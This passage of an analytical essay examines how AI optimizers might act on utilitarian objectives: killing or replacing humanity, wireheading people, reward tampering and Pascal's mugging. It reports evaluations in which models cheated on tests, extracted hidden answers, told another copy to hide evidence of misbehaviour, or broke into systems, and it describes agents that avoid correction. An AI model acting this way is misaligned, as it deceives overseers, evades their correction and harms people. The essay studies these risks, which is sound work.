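The traditional utilitarian picks the third option. The negative utilitarian is indifferent between the second and fourth, and ranks the third option last because it contains the most suffering. This supports Knutsson's observation that in some situations only the traditional utilitarian would kill everyone. He finds those killings harder to accept than the ones Smart describes. Killing to prevent something worse is sometimes defensible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, but he doesn't think that extra happiness for new beings could justify killing.

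Knutsson's other views make this judgement easier for him than for most people. He denies that positive welfare exists, and reports that even his major accomplishments brought him mainly relief. Someone who has enjoyed life more may see greater value in billions of happy successors. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written warmly of a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Knutsson thinks Tännsjö may have had a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind, however.

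The parallel holds as an objection to a theory. Both theories imply that killing everyone would be right in some imaginable case, and a critic who rejects one theory for that reason needs to explain why the same reason doesn't rule out the other. The parallel is less exact as a forecast. A traditional utilitarian machine could create its happier beings and leave us alone. It would have a reason to kill us only if we got in its way or used resources that the new beings could put to better use, as super-beneficiaries could. A machine minimizing suffering would have a reason to kill us even if we used no resources and never interfered.

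Replacement is also harder than elimination, because it requires conscious beings with better lives than ours, whereas elimination requires only power. If the traditional utilitarian machine killed everyone and its replacements turned out to feel nothing, its score in the table would fall from 60 to zero, while the negative utilitarian machine would get the best possible score after the same mistake. The traditional machine therefore has a reason to test its replacements before doing anything irreversible. Knutsson himself thinks a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI would plausibly be best by traditional utilitarian standards.

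But he doubts that elimination alone is the more realistic danger. He thinks AI is one of the more likely causes of human extinction, and that an AI that killed us might go on to create vast numbers of sentient beings. He tentatively judges the two kinds of killing about equally likely to become optimal. That view is reasonable if people released an AI whose goals they didn't understand. It doesn't apply to a machine that reliably minimizes suffering, because such a machine would not create beings who suffer.

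Traditional utilitarianism can even favour an empty world if the future contains more suffering than happiness. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, so the ratings are rough at best. If the total of happiness minus suffering is negative, a weak agent that could only end the world or leave it alone would do better to end it. A powerful agent could close the farms, improve the animals' lives and keep the happiness, so a traditional utilitarian with more power is less likely to choose an empty world.

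People now argue about replacement as a practical matter. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that many AI developers lean towards total utilitarianism, and that some might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines. It cites an estimate by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The piece concedes that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse extinction.

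### Giving happiness some weight

Few people who care most about suffering accept the strict view. *Weak* negative utilitarianism counts happiness too, but gives suffering more weight. *Lexical* versions count happiness only to break ties between worlds with equal suffering. The EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* describes a *lexical threshold* version, in which happiness can outweigh suffering only up to a certain amount of suffering, however much happiness there is.

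Suppose the weak version counts each unit of suffering w times. Of the four options above, creating happier beings is best if w is below 3.5, and altering everyone is best if w is above 3.5. If the agent can't alter people, it kills and replaces them when w is below 5 and kills them without replacing them when w is above 5. No value of w makes it best to leave the world as it is.

The lexical version ranks altering everyone highest, because that option has no suffering and some happiness. But if even one of the altered people would feel a moment's pain, it ranks killing everyone higher, because happiness can break a tie between options with no suffering but can't make up for any suffering.

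Now suppose the threshold version allows happiness to outweigh up to 50 units of suffering at equal weight. Creating happier beings involves 60 units of suffering, so it is worse than an empty world. Altering everyone is still best, but if that isn't feasible, the agent leaves the world as it is. It would no longer leave it that way if the world's suffering rose from 40 to 51, however much happiness rose too. People who adopt this version to avoid Smart's conclusion therefore need to know how much suffering the future will contain, as well as where the threshold lies.

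### Restricting the objective

A designer might instead keep the strict objective and add a restriction. This may help, because Smart's counterexample is the option that scores highest on the objective, but the machine will then choose the highest-scoring option still allowed.

| Restriction | Does an empty world still score highest? | What else scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| Count only people alive now | Yes | Painless lives for them, whatever happens to later generations |
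| Count only the next century | Yes | Keeping everyone unconscious until it ends |
| Forbid killing | The machine may not create it by killing | Permanent unconsciousness, or minds that cannot suffer |
| Forbid killing and unconsciousness | The machine may not create it by killing | Minds that cannot suffer |

Smart's argument still works under the first restriction because it doesn't depend on huge future populations. Its premise concerns only the people alive when the ruler acts, and killing them prevents all their future suffering. The restriction also strengthens the case for using the weapon, because wild animals, newly evolved creatures and distant aliens no longer count. It does protect people from a traditional utilitarian machine that would kill them to make room for happier beings, since the new beings' happiness wouldn't count either. But that machine would then try to make present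 people as happy as possible, even if that meant terrible lives for later generations.

Limiting the goal to the next hundred years has a similar weakness, because an empty world would have no suffering in that time and life is unlikely to evolve again so soon. With the limit, the machine could also meet the goal reversibly, by putting everyone to sleep for a century. But the goal would give it no reason to choose that over killing them, and wouldn't count any suffering after they woke.

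A rule against killing changes the result. Tabatabaei proposes something similar, adding a right to life to negative utilitarianism. A machine that obeyed the rule could prevent all births and let the population die out, but that would leave decades of suffering, so it would score below making everyone permanently unconscious today. The designer would also have to stop the machine from building a second machine without the rule, or from persuading people to kill one another.

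If the designer forbids unconsciousness as well, the machine can still remove people's capacity to suffer. They could keep their homes, work and families, but a parent would feel no grief when a child died. Some people would welcome such a life. Others think that grief is part of loving someone, and Tabatabaei suggests that suffering may help people grow morally. The machine would have no reason to preserve anything else in people's minds, such as pleasure or affection, and it would remove their attachments to one another if that were the surest way to prevent grief.

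## The experience machine and AI systems that pursue their own score

Nozick used the experience machine to test whether anything besides how a life feels makes it go well. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Once inside, they would not know that the experiences were artificial. In this version the user comes out every two years, and in a 1989 version the choice is for life. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain sort of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not.

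His target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person who lives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the case counts equally against any theory on which only mental states matter. It also says the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse the machine, and the best explanation is supposed to be that contact with reality is valuable in itself.

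Nozick asked what would be good for one person, and told readers to ignore problems such as who would service the machines. A hedonistic utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure, would usually stay out of the machine, because she could add more pleasure by persuading two other people to plug in than by plugging in herself. An AI system that maximized human pleasure would not face that choice, and it could service the machines itself. It could also plug in people who had refused, since its objective gives no weight to consent.

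### What a pleasure-maximizer would choose

Nozick's machine has to simulate the novel, the friend and everything else in the user's life. A pleasure-maximizer would need this simulation only if it couldn't produce the same pleasure more directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that switched on the current, and forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in patients with electrodes in their brains. So crude direct stimulation has been feasible for seventy years, although the button-pressing shows that the rats wanted the current, not that they enjoyed it.

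What a maximizer would do also depends on whose pleasure counts. Suppose there are 100 people, and compare four ways of using a fixed supply of energy. The figures are invented, and only the last row allows the machine to create new minds:

| Use of the energy | Pleasure of each | Energy for each | Total from 400 units | Total from 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lives | 2 | 3 | 200 | 132 |
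| Experience machines | 12 | 4 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Direct stimulation | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small digital minds | 1 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

If only the 100 people count, the maximizer chooses experience machines when it has 400 units and direct stimulation when it has 200, because 200 units would provide machines for only half of them. If direct stimulation felt better than a simulated life, the maximizer would choose it with either amount. If new minds count too, the maximizer uses all its units on them, with hedonium as the extreme case, and the 100 people get nothing.

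Nozick's machine therefore scores highest only if the objective is limited to existing people, simulated lives feel better than anything an electrode can produce, and energy is plentiful. Designers might well limit the objective to existing people to stop a machine from replacing us, but that would make the machine more likely to put us in tanks. A search would also find an electrode more easily than a convincing simulated world, because the electrode is one simple intervention that experimenters have already tried.

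When Kelly Inglis described a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure through direct stimulation, without any simulated world, only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought it would be a good future.

### Why people refuse the machine

Refusals support Nozick's argument only if people refuse because they value reality. They might instead want to keep the life they have, whatever it is like. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational.

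The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine they had been living in a machine all along, then asked whether they would like to unplug. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

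Dan Weijers then compared different versions of the case in a single survey. As Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, explains, he handed out forms in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, and each student answered one of seven versions. One was Nozick's own. Another was designed to reduce bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. The main results of the two studies were:

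| Choice | Respondents | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in, as in Nozick's version | 79 | 84% |
| Unplug and be a prisoner | 24 | 13% |
| Unplug, with nothing said about real life | 24 | 54% |
| Unplug and be a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| A stranger who has spent half his life plugged in | 77 | 45% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent figure from De Brigard's study, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. Someone might well stay in the machine to avoid prison without having a status quo bias. The Monaco result is better evidence of that bias, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) argues that status quo bias best explains why people refuse both to enter a machine and to leave one.

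But it can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to unplug. Almost none would have if the students had cared only about keeping their familiar lives. The groups were also small. With 13 of 24 students choosing reality, the true share could easily be anywhere from 35 to 72 per cent.

Weijers's own figures also suggest that support for the machine rose for several reasons. It was 40 percentage points higher in the version about the stranger than in Nozick's. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to neutralizing the status quo. Asking about a stranger should also weaken people's attachment to their own lives, so the status quo might account for as many as 24 points, but the other 16 would still come from removing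 irrelevant details.

One of those other things may be the people we would leave behind. Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would lose all their relationships by unplugging. To test this, Weijers surveyed American adults online about a tidied version of the case, and 42 per cent of 140 people said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines of their own and would no longer be in contact, and 68 per cent of this group said the same. Many people who seem to choose reality may therefore be choosing to stay with their family and friends.

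Reality may still matter when choosing it means giving up no pleasure. In a survey by Rowland, more than 90 per cent of respondents said a stranger should choose a real life over an equally pleasant one in a machine. However, Rowland didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, so we can't tell how many would have said so. Weijers concluded that his least biased version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

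None of these answers would change what a pleasure-maximizing AI system did, but they would affect one that aimed to satisfy preferences. Most people would refuse to enter Nozick's machine, so a system that counted their current preferences would not plug them in, but one that counted only their approval afterwards could do so while they slept and never tell them. Even if it told them, De Brigard's results suggest that about half might choose to stay.

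### Tampering with the reward

A person in Nozick's machine has the experiences that normally come with success, without succeeding. AI researchers worry about a similar failure in reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number meant to track how well the agent does its task, but the agent might find a way to raise the number without doing the task.

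Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. This process includes a program that calculates the reward, the sensors that supply it with data, and sometimes a way for the user to correct the program. An agent can tamper with the program or the feedback that trains it, or feed the program misleading data.

Their example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. By mistake, the program starts by giving +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. But the agent can also change either setting itself by standing on a particular square. Suppose the grid has two rocks and one diamond:

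| What the agent does | For a rock | For a diamond | What it delivers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user | +1 | −1 | Two rocks | 2 |
| Visits the user | −1 | +1 | One diamond | 1 |
| Changes the diamond setting itself | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 |

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will choose the last row. In another version, the program calculates the reward from a camera's image, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over the lens. Since the camera covers four squares, the agent can collect a reward of 4 in the goal area without moving any diamonds.

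This definition of tampering excludes what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, in which an agent leaves the program and its data alone but finds a state that the program scores too highly. A machine meant to make people happy would be tampering if it instead changed its own record of how happy they were. A total-utilitarian machine that created Parfit's world Z would not be tampering, because it would really have produced the greatest available sum of welfare.

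Everitt and colleagues argue that designers can remove the incentive to tamper with the program by having the agent judge every plan by its current settings. Under the settings it starts with, delivering everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 it gets for delivering only the rocks, so it has no reason to change the diamond setting. Somebody who wants to write a great novel can refuse Nozick's machine in the same way. She knows she would be satisfied inside it, but she judges the offer by what she wants now, and she wouldn't actually write the novel in the machine.

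However, an agent that judges plans this way may also avoid the user, because a correction would make it stop delivering rocks later. Everitt and colleagues describe another design that plans as if its settings will never change, so it neither seeks nor avoids correction. In their example, this agent passes the user on its way, accepts the correction and delivers the diamond. Fake pictures need a separate remedy, such as basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are rather than on what the camera shows.

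Whether a machine would pursue its own score therefore depends partly on what its objective refers to. If the objective is the number that the program produces, tampering may be the most efficient way to raise it. If the objective is a state of the world, and the machine judges plans by that objective, falsifying the score doesn't help. But this doesn't protect us if the objective is bad. A machine whose objective was the greatest pleasure for existing people would leave its own score alone, but it would put electrodes in our brains to produce that pleasure.

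### What recent systems do

Researchers use the broader term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose, whether by tampering or by gaming. Much of the recent evidence comes from programming tasks, because developers often train and test AI systems on whether their code passes automated tests.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same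 agent software, though it didn't publish a percentage. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

The cheating made it almost impossible to say how capable the model was. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

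| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solves five honestly, cheats in ten and fails in five. Its success rate is 25 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if we discard those attempts, and 75 per cent if cheating counts as success. METR's set of tasks also has few long ones. According to an earlier post by METR (2026), 31 of its 228 tasks take a person at least eight hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative tasks.

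GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's usual method, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It can do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks by the most generous method. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and believes, based on other evidence, that the model is not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

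Other evaluators have found very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives exploit rates for AI agents that use software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent, GPT-4o scored 0.9 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially in harder versions. A capable model therefore need not exploit every opening, though the 0 per cent scores apply only to the openings in this benchmark.

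*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests, rather than by looking for individual acts of cheating. Agents attempted 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to a whole operating system. They could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. This gap shows that the visible score overstates the quality of the program, but it doesn't show why, because a model that tried honestly to write a good program and made mistakes in combining its parts would have a gap too.

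In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on 20 difficult problems from three large open-source projects, after removing every copy of the answers from the test environment. Nearly all the models searched for an answer anyway. They usually began with an honest attempt, then looked for a later version of the project that might contain the solution, and some went on to search the rest of the computer. Such searches were rare on easy problems. Gui chose the problems to be hard enough to provoke reward hacking, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Some of the searches may have been innocent, since a programmer who is stuck might look through the installed software for help.

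### How far the shortcuts go

Some of this behaviour would have seemed far-fetched a few years ago. When Everitt and colleagues wrote, most of their examples of AI systems tampering with rewards were hypothetical, and they thought existing agents mostly weren't capable of serious tampering. Since then, METR has caught a model extracting hidden tests and answers. METR also says OpenAI reported incidents to it in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

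These are still very different from the state that would maximize an agent's reward over the long run. An agent that could tamper freely would do best to set its reward to the highest possible value, keep it there, and stop anyone from correcting it. The evaluators' reports on programming tasks describe nothing like this. The models were trying to pass one set of tests, usually by finding the answer.

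How developers score these tasks helps explain the difference. A program that passes every test gets the maximum score. An honest solution, a copied answer and a rewritten scoring program all get that score, so the model gains nothing by choosing the most extreme one. It produces whichever one its search reaches first. That fits Gui's observation that models tend to look for the answer after an honest attempt has stalled.

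Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during training, in environments where the answer was available. This would explain why they kept looking for it where there was nothing to find. But Gui studied finished models, not their training, and a model that was planning carefully might behave the same way, since it loses little by looking once it is stuck.

The evidence suggests that these systems take shortcuts close to the task rather than searching for the best state their score allows. This is only partly reassuring, because which shortcuts are close depends on the system's skills. A model that can break into a protected computer has shortcuts that a weaker model lacks, even if it searches no more widely. The score may also no longer have a maximum. If developers rewarded an agent for every hour in which some number stayed high, the agent would always score higher by securing that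 number for another year than by stopping.

METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if later models cheated much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

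## Pascal's mugging and outcomes too improbable to expect

The cases so far depend on whether an optimizer could bring about the state a philosopher describes. In Pascal's mugging, the optimizer acts for the sake of a state it will almost certainly never reach. The name comes from Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. Pascal's mugging leads to a similar conclusion with finite rewards.

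In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside your universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this arrow notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion. He values each happy day equally, so his expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16, or 100 happy days, minus the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet.

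The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose a machine could spend some money on a hospital or give it to a mugger:

| Use of the money | Value if it works | Probability | Expected value | What almost certainly happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 units of good |
| Mugger | 10^30 | 10^-20 | 10^10 | Nothing |

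The mugger's offer is ten million times better by this standard, so the machine would accept it even if the probability were a million times lower.

### Influence without success

If the machine paid a million such muggers, the chance that even one would keep his promise would be at most one in 100 trillion, so we should expect it to give away everything it has and get nothing in return.

The tests of feasibility, ranking and search therefore apply here to the act of paying, not to the promised state. Paying is feasible, it has a higher expected value than any ordinary use of the money, and the machine doesn't have to search for it because the mugger suggests it. The promised state only needs a high enough probability in the machine's calculation to outweigh everything else. So a counterexample can matter even if no optimizer ever reaches the state it describes.

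This also weakens the protection that limited resources gave against the Repugnant Conclusion. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that there aren't 3^^^3 people and that no machine could simulate them. That is almost certainly right, but a machine that maximizes expected value still counts the small chance that it is wrong. Suppose known physics allows at most 10^25 units of welfare, and the machine assigns a probability of 10^-20 to a rival theory on which it could produce 10^50. The rival theory then adds 10^30 units of expected welfare, 100,000 times the most that known physics allows.

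Another commenter thought the possibilities would cancel out, since paying the mugger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. That argument works only if they cancel almost exactly. If paying raised the probability of saving 10^30 lives by only 10^-25, it would still save 100,000 lives in expectation. Somebody replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance, which is a reason to expect the two probabilities to differ.

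Yudkowsky feared that tiny differences like this would dominate everything an AI did. This could happen even without a mugger, since almost any act might slightly change the probability of something enormous. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and small but realistic chances that everyday actions affect it.

### Values that grow faster than probabilities shrink

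The mugging works only if value has no upper limit, or a very high one, and the probability of a promise doesn't fall fast enough as the promise gets bigger. The expected value of a promise depends on how its probability falls:

| Happy days promised | Probability fixed at 10^-16 | Probability of 1 in the number promised | Probability of 1 in its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 100 | 1 | 10^-18 |
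| 10^30 | 10^14 | 1 | 10^-30 |
| 10^50 | 10^34 | 1 | 10^-50 |

Bostrom's Pascal sensibly gives the mugger perhaps one chance in a thousand of returning ten times his money, and a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times his money. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning, but asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Once Pascal gives a fixed probability, the mugger can promise enough to make up for how small it is.

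Yudkowsky gives a reason a machine might make Pascal's mistake. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of learning from evidence, assigns each hypothesis an initial probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Ten more bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less probable, but they can increase the number of lives at stake by far more, because a very short program can describe 3^^^^3.

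de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result of this kind. He considers an agent that takes seriously every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence. It gives each one at least some minimum probability, which a program could calculate from the hypothesis's position in a list. If the agent's utility function (the formula that scores outcomes) is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any act it hasn't yet tried is undefined. The proof has four steps:

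1. List all possible programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n produces. B(n) overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each n, construct a hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far but predicts an outcome with a utility of at least B(n), positive or negative.
3. The minimum probabilities of these hypotheses shrink at a computable rate, so B(n) is infinitely often larger than 1 divided by the probability.
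4. Infinitely many terms in the sum of probability times utility are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum never settles on a value.

An agent in this position wouldn't necessarily pay the mugger, because it couldn't use expected utility to compare paying with refusing. A real program could consider only finitely many hypotheses, so it would get a finite answer, but the answer might depend on where its list stopped. In the St. Petersburg game, for example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so a program that considers 20 tosses values the game at $20 and one that considers a million values it at $1 million.

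de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, but only if their utility depends on what they perceive. He compares this assumption to supposing that people care about their perception of their family rather than about their family. Total utilitarianism is about welfare in the world, so this version doesn't apply to it directly, though he thinks the argument might generalize. He suggests several ways to avoid the result, such as considering fewer hypotheses, and thinks that bounding the utility function may be the simplest.

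### Three repairs and their costs

A bounded utility function limits how much any outcome can be worth. If the limit is 10^12 units, a mugger's promise with a probability of 10^-20 adds at most 10^-8 units of expected utility, and the machine funds the hospital. But the limit has to be low enough. If it were 10^25, the promise would still be worth up to 100,000 units in expectation, and the machine would choose the mugger's offer over the hospital.

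A low ceiling on the score distorts other choices. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) suppose that 10^10 years of happy life would come very close to the ceiling, and compare two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The extra happy years add almost nothing to the score, so the extra second of misery can make the 10^80-year bet score lower.

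If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could also add almost no value, if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies. A ceiling can even encourage long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits hardly count. A bounded maximizer might therefore choose an action that helps a few people only if the past was terrible over one that helps everyone if it was good.

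Another repair is to ignore very small probabilities. *Summary*, an account of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, points out that this blocks the mugging. The essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled reason to ignore such probabilities, but says that the choice of threshold remains somewhat arbitrary.

The simplest version fails because we can divide any outcome into many slightly different ones. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years covers countless ways those years might go, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a rule that ignores the best and worst outcomes up to a small total probability, except to break ties. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the agent still prefers a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 of some vast reward to any sure thing, so a slightly more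 convincing mugger would succeed. The agent would also ignore a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction except to break ties, which would be dangerous in a machine that controlled anything important.

A machine could instead give large claims a lower initial probability. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which reduces a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people the agent could supposedly affect. If the mugger's offer involved 10^30 people, its probability would fall from 10^-20 to 10^-50, and its expected value from 10^10 to 10^-20. De Blanc's theorem wouldn't apply, because the probabilities would no longer have a computable minimum.

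The article also reports Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could suppress hypotheses that deserve attention. If the machine really could affect 10^30 future people, it would need evidence 10^30 times as likely on that hypothesis as on its rivals just to cancel the penalty. Yudkowsky had earlier considered a similar penalty for hypotheses that require a lot of computation. He called it a hack and asked whether it would commit him to believing the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. The penalty stops the mugging by changing what the machine believes, so it could also make the machine wrong about the world.

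### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking uncertain options has an unwelcome implication. They imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then makes the same kind of offer again and again, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

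| Trades | Probability that the ticket works | Happy years if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 10 |
| 693 | 0.5 | 10^693 |
| 4,603 | 0.01 | 10^4,603 |
| 50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 | 10^50,000 |

Each trade looks excellent, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. A theory is *reckless* if it implies that we should accept the whole series, because that means giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. Russell (2021) discusses nearly the same view under the name "fanaticism" in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. A theory is *timid* if it implies that we should reject one of the trades, however large the reward, because that means refusing a tiny extra risk for an arbitrarily large gain. The only other possibility is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas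 mostly set this aside, but it would be awkward for an optimizer, since a circular ranking has no maximum.

Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities are both timid. Recklessness avoids their problems, but Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent must also value any chance of an infinite reward above every finite one. They imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even as they grow more certain that it will fail. A powerful machine could do this too, and it would waste those resources even if an infinite reward were impossible.

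Giving a reckless theory very little weight doesn't help if the machine combines theories by expected utility. Suppose its objective gives a weight of 0.999999 to a theory whose values never exceed 1,000 units, and one in a million to total welfare. A promise of 10^30 units with a probability of 10^-20 still adds 10,000 units to the score, more than the first theory ever can. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version, assuming that the agent prefers one option to another whenever the first is at least as good under every theory the agent takes seriously and better under at least one. They acknowledge that this might be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty this way.

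*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) suggests a less demanding rule than maximizing expected value. It requires an agent to choose an option only if that option is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney shows that if the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, this rule gives most of the plausible verdicts of expected value without requiring bets on sufficiently small probabilities. But the rule would then allow the machine either to pay the mugger or to refuse, so the machine's designers would still have to decide which it does.

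### Whether real systems reason this way

There seems to be no published test of Pascal's mugging on a real AI system, and no evidence that any existing system would give up something important for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. The closest evidence comes from *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. 25 or 26 of them gave finite amounts, with a median of $10 or $20, depending on a setting that controls how much answers vary.

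When Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, most of the models bid its exact expected value, $21, which gives full weight to a roughly one-in-a-million chance of winning about a million dollars. The low bids in the original game, which look like human caution, may therefore only reflect a habit of giving reasonable-looking answers. However, the models had no money to lose and may have treated the shorter game as an arithmetic problem.

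Studies of less extreme gambles give mixed results. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 99 per cent of gambles that were better than a sure amount by expected value, and only 3 per cent of those that were worse. The older GPT-4o mini took 83 per cent of the better gambles and 54 per cent of the worse ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models decided which contracts to accept roughly as if they were maximizing expected utility, given their own estimates of success. But *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor a leading psychological theory of human choice described the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model. A model that follows expected value at ordinary odds might still refuse a mugger, as most people would. Even a direct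 test would be hard to interpret, because a model's training data probably includes discussions of Pascal's mugging, and the model could be repeating the usual answer.

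## The transplant surgeon and the trolley

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagines a surgeon whose transplants never fail. Five of her patients will die today unless they get organs. Two need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his life for the five, and he says no. She could kill him anyway and save them all. Everyone Thomson asked said this would be wrong.

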